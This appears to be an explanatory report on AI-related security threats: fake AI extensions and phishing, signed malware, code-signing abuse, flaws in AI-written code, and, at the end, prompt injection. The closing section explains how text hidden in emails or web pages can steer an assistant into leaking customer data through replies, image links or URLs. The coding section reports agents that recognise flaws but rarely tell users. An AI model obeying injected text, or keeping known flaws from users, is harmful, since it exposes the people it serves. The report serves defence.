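An extension is a small program that adds features to a web browser. Many people install AI extensions to ask a chatbot questions alongside the page they are reading. The victim sees a malicious extension listed in the Chrome Web Store, Google's official catalogue, and only has to click once to install it and once more to accept its permissions.

In June 2026, Microsoft (2026) exposed a browser extension called "Search for perplexity ai", which imitated the AI search company Perplexity. It made itself the browser's default search engine and sent each search to a lookalike domain. The server there recorded the search and the user's internet address. The extension then forwarded the browser to a genuine search engine, so the user got normal results and had no reason to be suspicious. The extension also sent the characters typed in the address bar before the user pressed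 Enter. Browsers commonly send these characters to the default search engine to get suggestions, so the attacker only had to redirect them.

The extension's developers had accidentally or carelessly included the code for their server, which showed that they recorded searches on purpose. Microsoft found no conclusive evidence that they also stole passwords. Recording searches can expose confidential information that people type into the address bar, such as the names of clients or unreleased products, but it is a much smaller intrusion than a backdoor.

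Sophos' *Fake AI, real malware* found the extension at four of the company's customers. The store listing showed 10,000 users and an average of 4.7 stars from 67 reviews, which would have reassured anyone who checked its reputation. Google removed the extension after Microsoft's report, but Malwarebytes' *Fake Perplexity Chrome extension spies on your searches* (2026) warned that people who had already installed it were still at risk.

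A larger case involved Chrome extensions that copied people's conversations with ChatGPT and DeepSeek. More than 900,000 people had downloaded them, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Malicious Chrome extensions harvest AI conversations from 900K users* (2026). The most popular had 600,000 users and a "Featured" badge from Google. Microsoft detected activity from the extensions in more than 20,000 organizations' accounts. The extensions also recorded the address of nearly every page a user visited, including internal company sites. Users could refuse this data collection, but the next update switched it back on.

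Microsoft also saw agentic browsers, which use AI to carry out tasks on the web, download these extensions without asking the user for explicit approval. In those cases the attacker did not have to persuade a person, so training employees to be careful would not have helped, but a company policy that allowed only approved extensions might have.

### Phishing in an AI company's name

Unlike the other routes, phishing emails go to people who were not looking for anything and may already use the AI product. The emails usually steal information directly instead of installing software.

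From 20 to 22 April 2026, attackers sent emails in Anthropic's name to people at more than 2,000 organizations, most of them in the United States (62%) or Britain (18%). Microsoft reported that the emails accused recipients of violating Claude's usage policy and told them to appeal. An attached PDF contained an appeal number and a link. Anyone who clicked the link had to pass a human verification check, then copy an access code from an official-looking notice. These steps made the process look genuine, and the check probably also kept automated scanners away.

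The last page had gone offline before Microsoft could examine it. Microsoft concluded from similarities to other attacks that victims would have seen a Microsoft login page controlled by the attackers. Such a page sends the real login service whatever the victim types and keeps the session token that comes back. The attacker can then use the account, even if the victim had to enter a one-time code. Microsoft wrote in a heading that the campaign "collected credentials and access tokens", but its evidence for this is indirect. The figure of 2,000 counts organizations that received the emails, and Microsoft did not say how many lost an account.

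A campaign impersonating ChatGPT tried to steal credit card details. On 5 May, Microsoft detected 4,500 emails, 97% of them sent to South Africa, warning that recipients would lose ChatGPT Plus in seven days unless they added a new payment method. The wider campaign sent as many as 100,000 emails in a day. The "Update payment method" button led through several legitimate services before reaching the fake payment form, so a filter that checked only the first address would have found a legitimate site.

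These attacks can fail at the mail filter, the link or the login page. Passkeys help at the login page because a passkey works only on the site it was created for, so a fake page cannot reuse it. They do not protect credit card numbers that people type into a fake page.

### Imitated brands and invented products

Most of these attacks imitate something real, so the usual advice is to check that the website, publisher or sender is genuine. That check would have exposed the DeepSeek repository and the Claude appeal emails. The advice is worth following because imitations of known AI products also made up most of the AI-related cases in Sophos's review of a year's work.

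Checking that a program is authentic does not protect users from JustAskJacky, because Jacky is an invented character and the program does not imitate any legitimate company's product. Trend Micro noted that the criminals behind such programs often create entirely new applications instead of copying established brands. A cautious employee who checks will therefore find that the website is the official one and that the program comes from its actual developers.

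The websites for JustAskJacky and similar programs also looked respectable. G DATA found that they had no spelling mistakes and included pages such as "About" and "Terms & Conditions". People used to judge a website partly by the work put into it, but G DATA argued that language models have made that work much easier. It warned that careful habits that had protected people for 20 years may no longer be enough.

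Attackers also benefit from inventing a product because no company is protecting its name. Anthropic and DeepSeek have a reason to look for pages that misuse their names and get them removed, and a security company can search for new domains containing "claude". Jacky doesn't use an existing company's name, which may partly explain why its family of programs circulated for months, while the fake DeepSeek page was gone within weeks at most. But nobody searches for an assistant they have never heard of, so its operators had to attract people through advertisements, manipulated search results and links on forums, or by offering help with a common task such as finding a manual.

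Some cases combine a real name with a product that seems to be invented. "Claude-Pro Relay" used the name of Anthropic's assistant for a product the company does not appear to sell. The "Awesome AI Windows plugin" was invented, but its file name resembled that of Flux Pro AI, a real video and image tool. Checking the real company's product list would expose "Claude-Pro Relay" but probably not the plugin.

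To recognize an invented tool, an employee would have to ask who made it, whether anyone independent has examined it and whether the employer has approved it. Most people cannot answer the first two questions with much confidence. Red Canary therefore puts less weight on users' judgment and recommends restricting what they can install while giving them safe software for their jobs, which it calls the most challenging defense.

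## Why signed, newly written malware passes checks

People who can't judge an unfamiliar program often rely on their computer's automatic checks, and JustAskJacky passed the usual ones. Its installer had a valid signature. VirusTotal, a website that runs uploaded files through many antivirus engines, also showed no detections. When G DATA looked at JustAskJacky and several similar applications there in August 2025, none of the engines flagged any of them as malicious.

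### How code signing works

Code signing depends on certificate authorities, companies that Windows trusts to confirm who a software developer is. When a developer applies for a certificate, the authority checks the application against sources such as government registers and company databases. The checks are strictest for an Extended Validation (EV) certificate. The authority then issues a certificate that links the developer's name to a public key, and the developer keeps the matching private key secret.

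To sign a program, the developer computes its digital fingerprint, signs the fingerprint with the private key, and ships the signature and certificate with the program. Windows computes the fingerprint again, uses the public key to check that it matches the signed one, and confirms that a trusted authority issued the certificate. If anyone has changed the program since it was signed, the fingerprints won't match.

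Many browsers and operating systems show clear warnings about unsigned files, as Expel's *Code-signing certificate abuse in the Black Basta chat leaks* explains, so signing malware removes an obstacle for attackers. Many security tools also treat signed files as more trustworthy, according to Malwarebytes' *Fake malware-signing service Fox Tempest dismantled by Microsoft* (2026).

A timestamping service can record when a developer signed a program, so that Windows keeps accepting the signature and the program keeps working after the certificate expires. If the developer turns out to be a criminal, the authority that issued the certificate has to revoke it by announcing that it is no longer trustworthy, and choose the date the revocation takes effect. Signatures from before that date stay valid, so a date that is too late leaves some malware with a working signature.

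A valid signature proves that someone with the private key signed the file and that nobody has altered it since. It is also evidence that a certificate authority accepted the name on the certificate. It doesn't show that the program is harmless, because the authority checks the applicant and never sees the code. The named company may not be involved, since someone could have stolen its key or applied in its name. JustAskJacky's signature covers only the installer's contents, and the attackers' server can send new code at any time.

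### How attackers get certificates

An attacker can get malware signed by stealing a developer's private key, impersonating a real company or setting up a fake one. *Understanding the Status and Strategies of the Code Signing Abuse Ecosystem* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines more than 3.2 million signed malicious Windows files. It identifies 23,252 abused certificates from trusted authorities but establishes the attackers' method for only about 600. Stolen keys account for 284 of those, the largest group.

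Participants in a meeting of the CA/Browser Forum, an industry body that sets rules for certificates, instead considered theft relatively rare (*2025-10-17 Minutes of the Code Signing Certificate Working Group*, 2025). They reasoned that a large campaign needs new certificates more often than thieves can supply them, and they mostly saw attackers using shell companies and impersonation. Their account is probably the better guide to ordinary cybercrime, since Zhao and colleagues could classify a certificate only if its authority had published a reason for revoking it, or if it resembled one they had already classified.

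Identity checks are hard to make secure, because much of the information they rely on is public and some of it is easy to change. Some criminals register a company and wait three years before requesting certificates, because younger companies face additional checks. Others take over dormant companies in countries where the registry barely checks who is updating a record. Video calls with applicants reduced abuse at first, but attackers then hired people to appear in them. Certificate authorities noticed different applicants sitting in front of the same background.

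In April 2026, attackers broke into DigiCert, a certificate authority. They sent its support staff malware disguised as a customer's screenshot, then used an infected computer to find codes for collecting certificates that customers had ordered. SecurityWeek's *DigiCert Revokes Certificates After Support Portal Hack* reports that the company revoked 60 certificates, 27 of which it explicitly linked to the attacker. According to SANS, a security training organization, DigiCert backdated the revocations to the day each certificate was issued, so no signature made with those certificates remained valid.

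Red Canary lists five revoked certificates, each naming a different company, that had been used to sign JustAskJacky's installers. All five were EV certificates issued by Sectigo.

| Company on the certificate | Valid from | Valid to |
|---|---|---|
| DataX Engine LLC | 19 July 2024 | 19 July 2025 |
| Pixel Catalyst Media LLC | 17 January 2025 | 17 January 2028 |
| App Interplace LLC | 22 January 2025 | 22 January 2028 |
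| Fusion Core Reach LLC | 14 March 2025 | 14 March 2026 |
| Method Marketing Media LLC | 25 June 2025 | 25 June 2026 |

It is unclear from the names whether these were working businesses, shells or victims of impersonation. The two three-year certificates are unusual. One participant in the CA/Browser Forum meeting estimated that about 95% of abused certificates were valid for one year, because attackers expect revocation and avoid longer ones. Whoever bought these two may have expected to stay unnoticed for longer or wanted to look like an ordinary business.

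A short certificate lifetime will soon be less useful as a clue that software is malicious. Security Boulevard's *Code Signing Certificate Validity Changes Now in Effect from February 2026* reports that the industry has shortened the maximum lifetime for all code signing certificates, so honest companies' certificates will look more like attackers'. Attackers will also have to pass identity checks more often.

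Revocation came only after the attackers had distributed JustAskJacky. Revoking a certificate makes the installer look suspicious to new victims, but it probably doesn't help a computer that already has the backdoor, because the scheduled task starts Node.js, not the signed installer. Palmer said the signatures on the program DART found were valid. DART may have examined the program before the revocation, or the attackers may have used a certificate that nobody had reported.

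Zhao and colleagues found that authorities had revoked only 17.56% of the 11,797 certificates that had signed malware, as opposed to merely unwanted software. Among revoked certificates with timestamped signatures, almost a quarter had an effective revocation date that was too late. Authorities may have been unable to revoke some other certificates because their own issuing certificates had expired and they could no longer sign the revocation announcement. These figures include certificates from many years ago, and authorities have revoked a larger share of recent ones, so the current revocation rate is probably higher than 17.56%.

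### Fox Tempest's signing service

From at least May 2025, criminals could pay a group that Microsoft calls Fox Tempest to sign their malware instead of applying for certificates themselves. The group got its certificates from Artifact Signing, a Microsoft service that lets developers sign software online. Microsoft thinks the group very likely passed the identity checks with stolen American and Canadian identities. Fox Tempest opened hundreds of accounts and created more than 1,000 certificates.

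Customers at first uploaded their malware to a website, signspace.cloud, and received a signed copy. In February 2026, Fox Tempest began giving them access to virtual machines (computers simulated in software on a rented server) already set up for signing. Prices on the order form, which was in English and Russian, started at $5,000, and customers who paid more moved up the queue. An ordinary one-year certificate from DigiCert costs $539, according to Zhao and colleagues, so the customers were paying mainly to avoid the identity check.

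One customer, the ransomware group Vanilla Tempest, had Fox Tempest sign fake installers for Microsoft Teams, then bought advertisements to reach people searching for the real program. The installers contained a backdoor called Oyster, and in some cases the group then deployed ransomware. Fox Tempest also signed Vidar, the infostealer behind the fake AI video plugin.

Each certificate was valid for only 72 hours, which limited how long an attacker could use it to sign new files. But a timestamped signature remains valid after its certificate expires, so Microsoft still had to revoke the certificates. The short lifetime may even have helped the attackers, because a defender who blocked one certificate would soon have faced malware signed with another.

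Microsoft revoked more than 1,000 certificates that it attributed to Fox Tempest. Microsoft's *Disrupting Fox Tempest* describes how, in May 2026, the company also unsealed a lawsuit against the group in New York, seized the group's website and took hundreds of virtual machines offline. The number of revocations shows that Microsoft's identity checks had failed on a large scale. Zhao and colleagues, whose files date from 2024 or earlier, had found unusually little abuse of Microsoft's certificates and suggested that the company might be highly effective at preventing it.

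Microsoft said that criminals complained of trouble reaching the service and that Fox Tempest tried to move its customers to another signing service. It is unclear whether the group succeeded, but attackers could still get certificates elsewhere either way.

In November, Rogue Authority's *The password manager waits for START* (2026) described a working password manager that downloads malware. Its EV certificate, valid from 1 October, named a small Norwegian company and was most likely fraudulent. Rogue Authority's *Five layers deep* (2026) found malware with a new EV certificate in the name of a Norwegian chiropractic practice. Anthropic's AI model Claude produced both analyses. No evidence in either case links it to Fox Tempest, but both show that attackers were still passing the strictest identity checks about six months after the disruption.

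### Scanning files and watching behavior

Antivirus software can examine a file without running it, which is called static scanning. The scanner compares the file's fingerprint with those of known malware and searches for code that analysts have seen in earlier attacks. Static scanning is quick and can stop a program before anyone opens it, but it depends heavily on someone having found similar malware before.

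Criminals have traditionally evaded static scanning by packing their malware. A packer compresses or encrypts a program so that the file looks unfamiliar, and adds code that restores the original when the file runs. An attacker who writes a program from scratch doesn't need a packer, because there is no earlier version for the scanner to recognize.

Behavioral detection looks at what a program does when it runs. Software that has never encountered JustAskJacky can still detect that a new application has scheduled Node.js to run a script several times a day. G DATA says these tasks are warning signs for an antivirus program. Red Canary recommends looking for the installer creating the task from a settings file in the user's own folders, which it saw consistently throughout 2025. Rewriting the script would not hide either sign, although the attackers could restart the backdoor another way.

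Legitimate programs also schedule tasks, often to check for updates, so a strict rule against doing so would produce false alarms. Malware can also avoid harmful actions while a security product is monitoring it. The fake password manager downloads its harmful part only after the user clicks a START button, so an automated test that never clicks it finds only a password manager. Participants in the CA/Browser Forum meeting described attackers who hide one malicious function in a large, otherwise harmless program, or stop test systems from downloading the harmful part.

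VirusTotal's clean result for Jacky is weak evidence of how a full antivirus product would have responded. G DATA points out that the engines on the site rely mostly on static scanning and lack many of the features of installed products. Criminals can also test their files there, or on underground copies of the service, and keep changing them until no engine flags them.

### Did language models bring back the trojan?

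G DATA argues that large language models, the technology behind chatbots, have brought back trojans that do something useful. For the previous 10 to 15 years, it says, such programs were comparatively rare because writing one took too much work. Criminals found it easier to pack old malware or attach it to someone else's application. A language model can now write a reasonably useful application and a convincing website, and because the code is new, static scanners don't recognize it.

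Its main example is TamperedChef, the recipe application that reads commands hidden in blank spaces. The application was not packed, yet no engine on VirusTotal detected it until six weeks after it was first submitted. Its code was neatly organized and full of explanatory comments, some of which accurately described how the program decoded and ran the attackers' commands. G DATA's analyst argued that malware writers have no reason to help investigators, whereas a language model adds comments unless someone removes them. The analyst called these strong indicators of AI use but admitted not knowing "for sure that an LLM was used".

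The six weeks seem to be weak evidence of AI authorship. Zhao and colleagues found that signed malware took an average of 50.83 days from signing to its first detection on VirusTotal, and many of their samples date from before language models could write a complete application. The comparison is rough because their count starts at signing, while G DATA's starts when somebody first submitted the file. TamperedChef also received its commands through recipes, so a static scanner would not have found the commands in the application, but a human programmer could have designed it the same way.

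The comments are better evidence that a language model helped write TamperedChef, because even a careless human programmer might hesitate to label the backdoor. Still, some programmers comment everything out of habit, and a criminal could have hired one who normally writes business software. A language model probably did help, but that doesn't mean the scanners missed the malware because of AI, since new code from a human would have been just as unfamiliar to them.

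The argument from code comments doesn't apply to JustAskJacky's backdoor, because the malware's developers scrambled the script with a public tool. Such a tool can make code look unfamiliar without AI.

G DATA's point about effort is more convincing, and it doesn't depend on who wrote TamperedChef. Creating a database of recipes and food pictures just to promote one malicious application would once have been too much work. Applications and websites that take less work to make could also help explain how the JustAskJacky family came to have more than a dozen titles. A language model can't supply a trusted signature, though, and Fox Tempest's customers were willing to pay thousands of dollars for one.

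G DATA's one example, whose authorship was inferred, is not enough to show whether AI-written malware evades scanners better than new malware written by people. Researchers would need to compare how long scanners take to detect each kind, using samples whose authorship they knew.

### Checking who signed a program

Red Canary suggests several questions an analyst can ask about a signer. Suppose an employee has installed NoteNanny, a fictional program that summarizes meetings. Its signature is valid, and the certificate names Larkspur Kitchen Fittings LLC.

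The analyst might first ask whether the company is a plausible publisher for the program. A kitchen supplier, for example, is an odd publisher for meeting software. It might also make software, but an attacker might have used its name. A very vague company name would be suspicious too, especially if a search found several possible matches but none that seemed likely to have made the program.

Next, the analyst looks up what else was signed with the certificate and finds a sudoku game and a PDF converter. This could be innocent if the signer is a contractor who builds applications for many clients. The analyst also finds other copies of NoteNanny signed by two unrelated companies, which is harder to explain innocently. After an authority revokes a certificate, attackers often need a new one, and they may get it in another company's name while keeping the same bait.

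The certificate is nine days old. Established companies often have a history of certificates under one name, while attackers have to keep replacing theirs. MITRE's *Detect Suspicious or Malicious Code Signing Abuse* (2025), guidance from an American nonprofit that catalogues attack techniques, also treats recently issued certificates and abnormal publisher details as warning signs. But legitimate companies also have new certificates when they are new or have just renewed.

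Red Canary says the answers probably won't confirm malicious intent and recommends using them to decide how much further to investigate. For NoteNanny, the analyst has good reason to run the program on an isolated computer to see whether it creates a scheduled task. The same questions would have raised doubts about malware with a chiropractor's signature, but they would have helped less with App Interplace LLC, which sounds like a company that makes apps and had a three-year certificate.

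## Security flaws in code written by AI

The attacks described so far mostly depend on deceiving someone. Bradshaw's claim that nearly half of AI code contains flaws instead concerns vulnerabilities in the software a company writes for itself.

### Where "nearly half" probably comes from

The most likely source of Bradshaw's figure is Veracode, an American company that sells tools for finding flaws in software. Veracode's *AI-Generated Code Poses Major Security Risks* (2025) reported that AI models had introduced a vulnerability (a flaw an attacker might use) in 45% of test cases. The wording in Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) is even closer to Bradshaw's: "nearly half of all AI-generated code contains known security vulnerabilities". Veracode added that this applies when nobody gives the model security guidance, a condition missing from Bradshaw's version.

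She may instead have been thinking of a study by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which found bugs in almost half of the code snippets that five models generated. The center chose prompts likely to produce insecure code and stressed that its evaluation was narrow. Veracode also chose tasks in which a model could easily make mistakes, so neither result describes AI-written code in general.

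For its 2025 study, Veracode gave more than 100 models 80 tasks. In each task, the model had to complete a function, a small unit of a program, from a comment describing what it should do. Each function could be completed securely or insecurely, and the instructions didn't mention security. The tasks covered four programming languages (Java, JavaScript, C# and Python) and four types of flaw, with five tasks for each combination. Veracode checked the answers with its own static analysis tool, which examines code without running it.

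Veracode tested for SQL injection, where text from a user can change a command sent to a database, and cross-site scripting, where such text can run as code in another visitor's browser. It also tested for log injection, where the text can forge entries in a program's records, and for weak cryptography.

The result has barely changed since. In July 2026, Veracode's *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026) put the average failure rate at 44%. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, failed 32% of the time. Models failed 70% of the Java tasks and 37% of the Python ones. Models built for coding were no safer than general ones. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, did about five percentage points better than the rest.

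### What the percentage measures

Suppose a model writes 100 code samples for Veracode's test, 25 for each type of flaw. At the average rates in the spring update, about 22 samples would fail on log injection and 21 on cross-site scripting, but only four or five on SQL injection and three or four on cryptography. (This adds up to about 51 failures, not 45, perhaps because Veracode calculated the rates for each flaw type from a different set of models.)

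Veracode's overall failure rate of nearly half is an average across four flaw types, and most of the failures come from two of them. The rate was about 16% for SQL injection and cryptography combined and about 86% for the other two, so a different mix of tasks would have produced a different overall rate.

A sample that fails the test also may not create an exploitable hole in a running product. Some of the 21 cross-site scripting failures may be false alarms, because the tool analyzes code without running it. Others might be used on pages that display only the company's own text, where an attacker couldn't insert anything harmful. Some web frameworks, the ready-made code on which developers build websites, neutralize dangerous characters before a page reaches the visitor. A reviewer might catch a few more flaws before release. That could leave two exploitable holes or 15, and Veracode's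 test doesn't show which because it covers only the samples, not the finished products. The log injection failures matter less for break-ins, since forging a log entry can mislead an investigator but usually doesn't give an attacker access.

The figure could also be too low for some purposes. A complete application contains hundreds of functions, so the chance that at least one has a flaw may be well above 45%. And a sample that passed could still have a kind of flaw that Veracode didn't look for.

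Studies of published code give much lower numbers. *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* (Schreiber and Tippe, 2025) examined 7,703 files on GitHub whose developers had credited an AI tool, mostly ChatGPT, and found an identifiable vulnerability in about 12%. But 39% of the files collected for the study involved documentation, which is unlikely to contain vulnerabilities. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 302,600 commits, or saved sets of changes, by AI assistants. Depending on the assistant, between 7.5% and 14.8% of commits introduced at least one problem of any kind. Of the problems found, 89.3% were "code smells", which make a program harder to maintain but not necessarily less secure. Almost a quarter of the problems tracked were still in the latest version of the code.

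### Coding agents in real projects

Many developers now give whole tasks to coding agents, which can read a project, edit several files and test the result. Veracode tested models without these abilities. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces SusVibes, a benchmark of 186 tasks from real open-source projects for testing agents. ("Vibe coding" means describing the software you want and barely checking the code.) In each task, the agent has to add a feature to an existing project. The projects average 236,000 lines. The researchers then run one set of tests to see whether the feature works and another to see whether it has a particular security flaw.

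SWE-agent running Claude 4 Sonnet solved the most tasks of any agent. Its code worked in 57% of tasks, but it both worked and was secure in only 11.8%. In one task it wrote a password check whose response time would let an attacker work out which usernames exist. An ordinary test of the login page wouldn't detect this.

The SusVibes tasks are unusually hard because each comes from a feature that human programmers first wrote insecurely and later had to repair. The original programmers would score zero on these tasks, because the tasks were selected from their failures. SusVibes therefore shows that agents often make security mistakes where people also made them, but not that agents write less secure code than people do.

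Endor Labs, which sells software security tools, has kept running SusVibes tasks with newer agents. The table combines the original result with later ones from Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* and from Compagna's *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot* and *GPT-6 Astra on Codex* (both 2026). The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Agent and model | Working | Working and secure | Share of working code that is insecure |
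|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent, Claude 4 Sonnet | 57.0% | 11.8% | 79% |
| Cursor, GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 24.0% | 72% |
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 67.6% | 20.1% | 70% |
| Claude Code, Opus 5 | 73.7% | 32.4% | 56% |
| Codex, GPT-6 Astra | 82.1% | 34.1% | 58% |
| Claude Code, Fable 5.1 | 87.2% | 37.4% | 57% |

The first row isn't strictly comparable with the others, because Endor Labs leaves out tasks with unreasonably strict tests and gives no credit for solutions that an agent copied or remembered. Still, newer models have clearly improved, even though Veracode's results were flat. One possible reason for the difference is that an agent can read the surrounding project to see, for instance, how it handles logins, while a model completing a single function has to guess. But the best agents still leave the flaw in more than half of their working solutions. Fable 5.1 beat Opus 5 mainly by producing working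 code more often.

Agents do better when they build something simple from scratch. In an April 2026 test by Amplifying, which benchmarks coding agents' decisions, two agents each built a web application six times and met about 84% of the main security requirements. The framework mattered more than the agent, with FastAPI applications scoring 92% to 96% and Next.js applications 73% to 75%.

### Whether security instructions help

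Zhao, Wang and colleagues told the agent exactly which type of flaw to avoid. This raised the share of solutions that were both working and secure only from 11.8% to 15.1%, and slightly fewer solutions worked. When the agent had to identify the risks itself, the secure share rose to 14.5%, but the working share fell from 57% to 50%. The agent seems to have focused more on security and less on making the feature work.

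More recent models respond better. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) had agents fill in missing code in real C and C++ projects, where there had once been a serious flaw. The agents did each task in two versions of the project, one where similar code elsewhere had the necessary safeguard and one where it didn't. The researchers then ran the finished program on an input known to trigger the flaw.

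All five agents copied the flaws they found. On average, the share of secure solutions was 35 percentage points lower in the flawed projects than in the safe ones. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it fell from 91% to 42%. A one-sentence reminder to follow security best practices raised Sol's score in the flawed projects to 68%, still far below the 100% it reached in the safe ones. Telling agents to match the project's existing style made the problem worse.

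When Sun and colleagues asked three of the agents to review their own flawed code for bugs, the agents identified the flaw about 70% of the time. They rarely mentioned it unless asked. Claude Opus 5.5 warned the user in 11.8% of cases, and three of the five models never did. Asking for a review therefore looks worthwhile, but the researchers requested reviews only of code they knew to be flawed, so it is unclear how many false alarms a review would raise in sound code.

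### Comparison with human programmers

A failure rate for AI-written code means little without a rate for human-written code to compare it with. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) compared pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project, from five AI coding agents and from humans. The human pull requests came from projects that also used agents, over the same months. An automated search for warning signs, such as passwords written directly into the code, found at least one in 2.9% of the agents' pull requests and 4.6% of the humans'.

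The agents' rates ranged from 1.6% for Cursor to 9.5% for Claude Code, but Claude Code's pull requests were about eight times as long as most others, which gave it more room for mistakes. The data end in July 2025, so they describe older models. People may also have given the agents easier work.

Other studies found the opposite. IBM cites one that found 2.74 times as many security issues in AI-assisted pull requests as in human ones. It also cites a report by the security company GitGuardian, which found that developers using Claude Code exposed passwords and keys more than twice as often as those working without AI. IBM says the first study also found vulnerabilities in "45% of development tasks", but that figure appears to come from Veracode's research. The results differ so much that the comparison probably depends on the agent, the task and what the researchers count.

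Kraishan's search also couldn't find missing access checks, one of the most dangerous mistakes, because unlike a password in the code, they leave no suspicious text for a program to search for.

### From a missing check to a break-in

Suppose a developer asks an agent to let administrators read an application's error log in a web browser. Compagna describes a real case of this in Home Assistant, software for controlling household devices. The vulnerable version served the log through a part of the web server that didn't check whether visitors had logged in. The feature seemed to work because administrators could read the log, but so could anyone else on the network who requested the same address.

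An attacker who found a password or an access token in the log could use it to log in as its owner. The missing check might never have harmed anyone if the log contained nothing useful or no attacker could reach the network. Human programmers made the original mistake. When Endor Labs gave agents the same feature to write, only Claude Code with Fable 5.1 avoided the mistake.

Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar*, which traces published vulnerabilities to AI-written code, lists one in an application called MyTube. A missing check let someone who had never logged in register a passkey and gain administrator rights. The lab attributes the faulty code to Claude Code.

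### Vulnerabilities, exposures and attacks

By 24 March 2026 the lab had traced 78 published vulnerabilities to AI-written code, 43 of them critical or high in severity. The monthly count rose from six in January to 15 in February and at least 35 in March, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*. More AI-written code, better detection by the lab and more people looking for flaws could all have contributed to the increase.

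These 78 flaws are a small part of the nearly 47,000 security notices the lab scanned. That doesn't show that AI code is safe, because the lab can attribute a flaw to an AI tool only if the tool left a trace, and many developers remove such traces. Hanqing Zhao, one of the lab's researchers, estimated in The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure* that the real number was five to ten times higher.

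Published vulnerabilities and many well-known exposures show that somebody found a flaw, but not that an attacker used it. The Next Web's *Lovable left thousands of projects exposed for 48 days* describes three security incidents at Lovable, a service that builds applications from written descriptions, which together exposed source code, database credentials and thousands of user records. The most recent involved a missing check on whether users owned the data they requested. Someone had reported the problem through Lovable's bug bounty program, which invites outsiders to report flaws, but the company closed the report and left the problem unfixed for 48 days. An attacker could have used the flaw in that time, but the article doesn't establish that one did. The flaw also seems to have been in Lovable's own service, and it is unclear whether AI wrote that part.

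Well-documented attacks on AI-written code are much harder to find. In the clearest case, the security company Intruder used AI-written code to build a honeypot, a decoy system meant to attract attackers. The code trusted part of a web request that the sender controls, and an attacker used this to insert malicious input. Aviatrix, a cloud security company, found no sign that the attacker stole data or reached other systems, and called the impact minimal. Zhao, Wang and colleagues say that criminals have exploited some flaws in vibe-coded software, but give no details.

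The record may be thin partly because investigators have little reason to ask who wrote a faulty line of code. Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) cites Verizon's finding that software vulnerabilities had become the most common way into organizations, at 31% of breaches. AI probably wrote some of the vulnerable software, but nobody has published a reliable estimate of how much. Bradshaw is correct that attackers can exploit flawed AI code, but the evidence that they often do so is still weak.

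### AI that finds and repairs flaws

Three weeks before the London talk, Microsoft announced that its AI had been finding flaws in Windows. Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* (2026) describes a system of more than 100 AI agents that search for possible flaws, debate whether they are real and then try to prove it. The system found four critical flaws that could let an attacker run code on a computer remotely. In a test on software that Microsoft had seeded with 21 vulnerabilities, it found all of them and raised no false alarms.

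The same system found more than 200 vulnerabilities in the core of Microsoft's version of the Linux operating system, according to CIO Dive. It automatically produced 182 demonstrations of how to trigger them, many of which were fully working attacks. A demonstration helps defenders decide what to fix first, but a criminal with a similar system could produce one and use it to break in. The benefit therefore depends on defenders finding flaws first and getting repairs to users in time.

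AI also helps write fixes. In *Agents on the Patch Path*, Segal, Segal and colleagues (2026) searched the code changes cited in GitHub's reviewed security advisories, which tell users about vulnerabilities, and found direct credits to AI agents in 448 advisories. More than half of the AI-associated advisories concerned high-severity or critical flaws. A credit doesn't prove that the agent wrote the security fix, and many developers leave no credit, so the true number could be lower or higher. GitHub didn't review these advisories clearly faster than others from the same months, but review speed is weak evidence of how quickly the fixes were written.

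GitHub's database gained 10,492 reviewed security advisories in less than nine months of 2026, compared with at most 3,693 in each of the three previous years. This could mean that developers are publishing more flawed code, that AI is finding more old flaws, or both.

People still have to check much of this work. Haynes (2026) calculated in *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less* that Fable 5.1 produced secure solutions to the Endor Labs tasks for about $10 each. But a buyer would have to read every solution to know which were secure, and Haynes estimated that this review would cost roughly $7,800.

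AI's effect on overall security risk probably differs between organizations. A company like Microsoft can use AI to search its code continuously for flaws, confirm the findings and send out updates, so AI may well make its products safer. A small business that publishes an AI-written customer portal without reviewing the code adds new flaws and leaves them unfixed, and attackers can use AI to look for them.

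It is uncertain whether AI increases or reduces the total number of security flaws in software, because the total depends on the amount of code as well as its quality. Sun and colleagues note Google's report that agents generate 75% of its new code. At Kraishan's rates, four or five of every 100 human pull requests would have a security warning sign. If agents let the same team produce 200 pull requests, about six would have one, even though each was less likely to.

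## How attackers misuse genuine AI assistants and agents

Attackers can exploit an AI assistant even if its code has no flaws, because it follows instructions in ordinary language and often reads text that strangers wrote. Asaolu's warning that useful AI can be "easily manipulated" probably covered this kind of attack as well as criminals' own use of chatbots.

### Why a useful assistant is a risk

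Suppose a sales manager has an assistant that can only summarize incoming email. An attacker who hides an instruction in an email can at worst make a summary misleading. If the company then connects the assistant to its customer database, a hidden instruction could make it look up confidential records, but they would appear only on the manager's screen. If the company also lets the assistant send replies, a single email could make it send the customer list to the attacker.

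In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) warns against combining private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate with outsiders. Attackers can get the data out by much less obvious routes than email. An assistant that loads an image from a website, or shows the user a link to click, can put the stolen data in the web address.

AI agents add risks because they can do damage without sending any data out, for instance by deleting files or making payments. Anthropic says that an agent in a web browser could encounter malicious instructions on any page or in any advertisement. The agent can also fill in forms, click buttons and download files, all of which an attacker could exploit.

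### How prompt injection works

Prompt injection means placing text in material that an AI system reads so that the system treats the text as an instruction. Microsoft (2025) explains how this can happen when a user asks an assistant to summarize a web page. The application combines the page's text with the user's request and gives both to the model. An attacker who controls the page can add a sentence that the model may treat as part of the request, and can hide it from the user by writing it in white on a white background.

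Willison, a software developer, named the technique after SQL injection, which programmers can mostly prevent by sending the command and the user's text to the database separately. But a language model receives everything as one sequence of text and can't reliably tell whose instructions to follow. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, add that programmers can't check natural language against a fixed format the way they can check a date or a phone number.

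In the prompt injection attacks described here, the user is the victim. People often confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking, in which a user persuades a chatbot to break its maker's rules.

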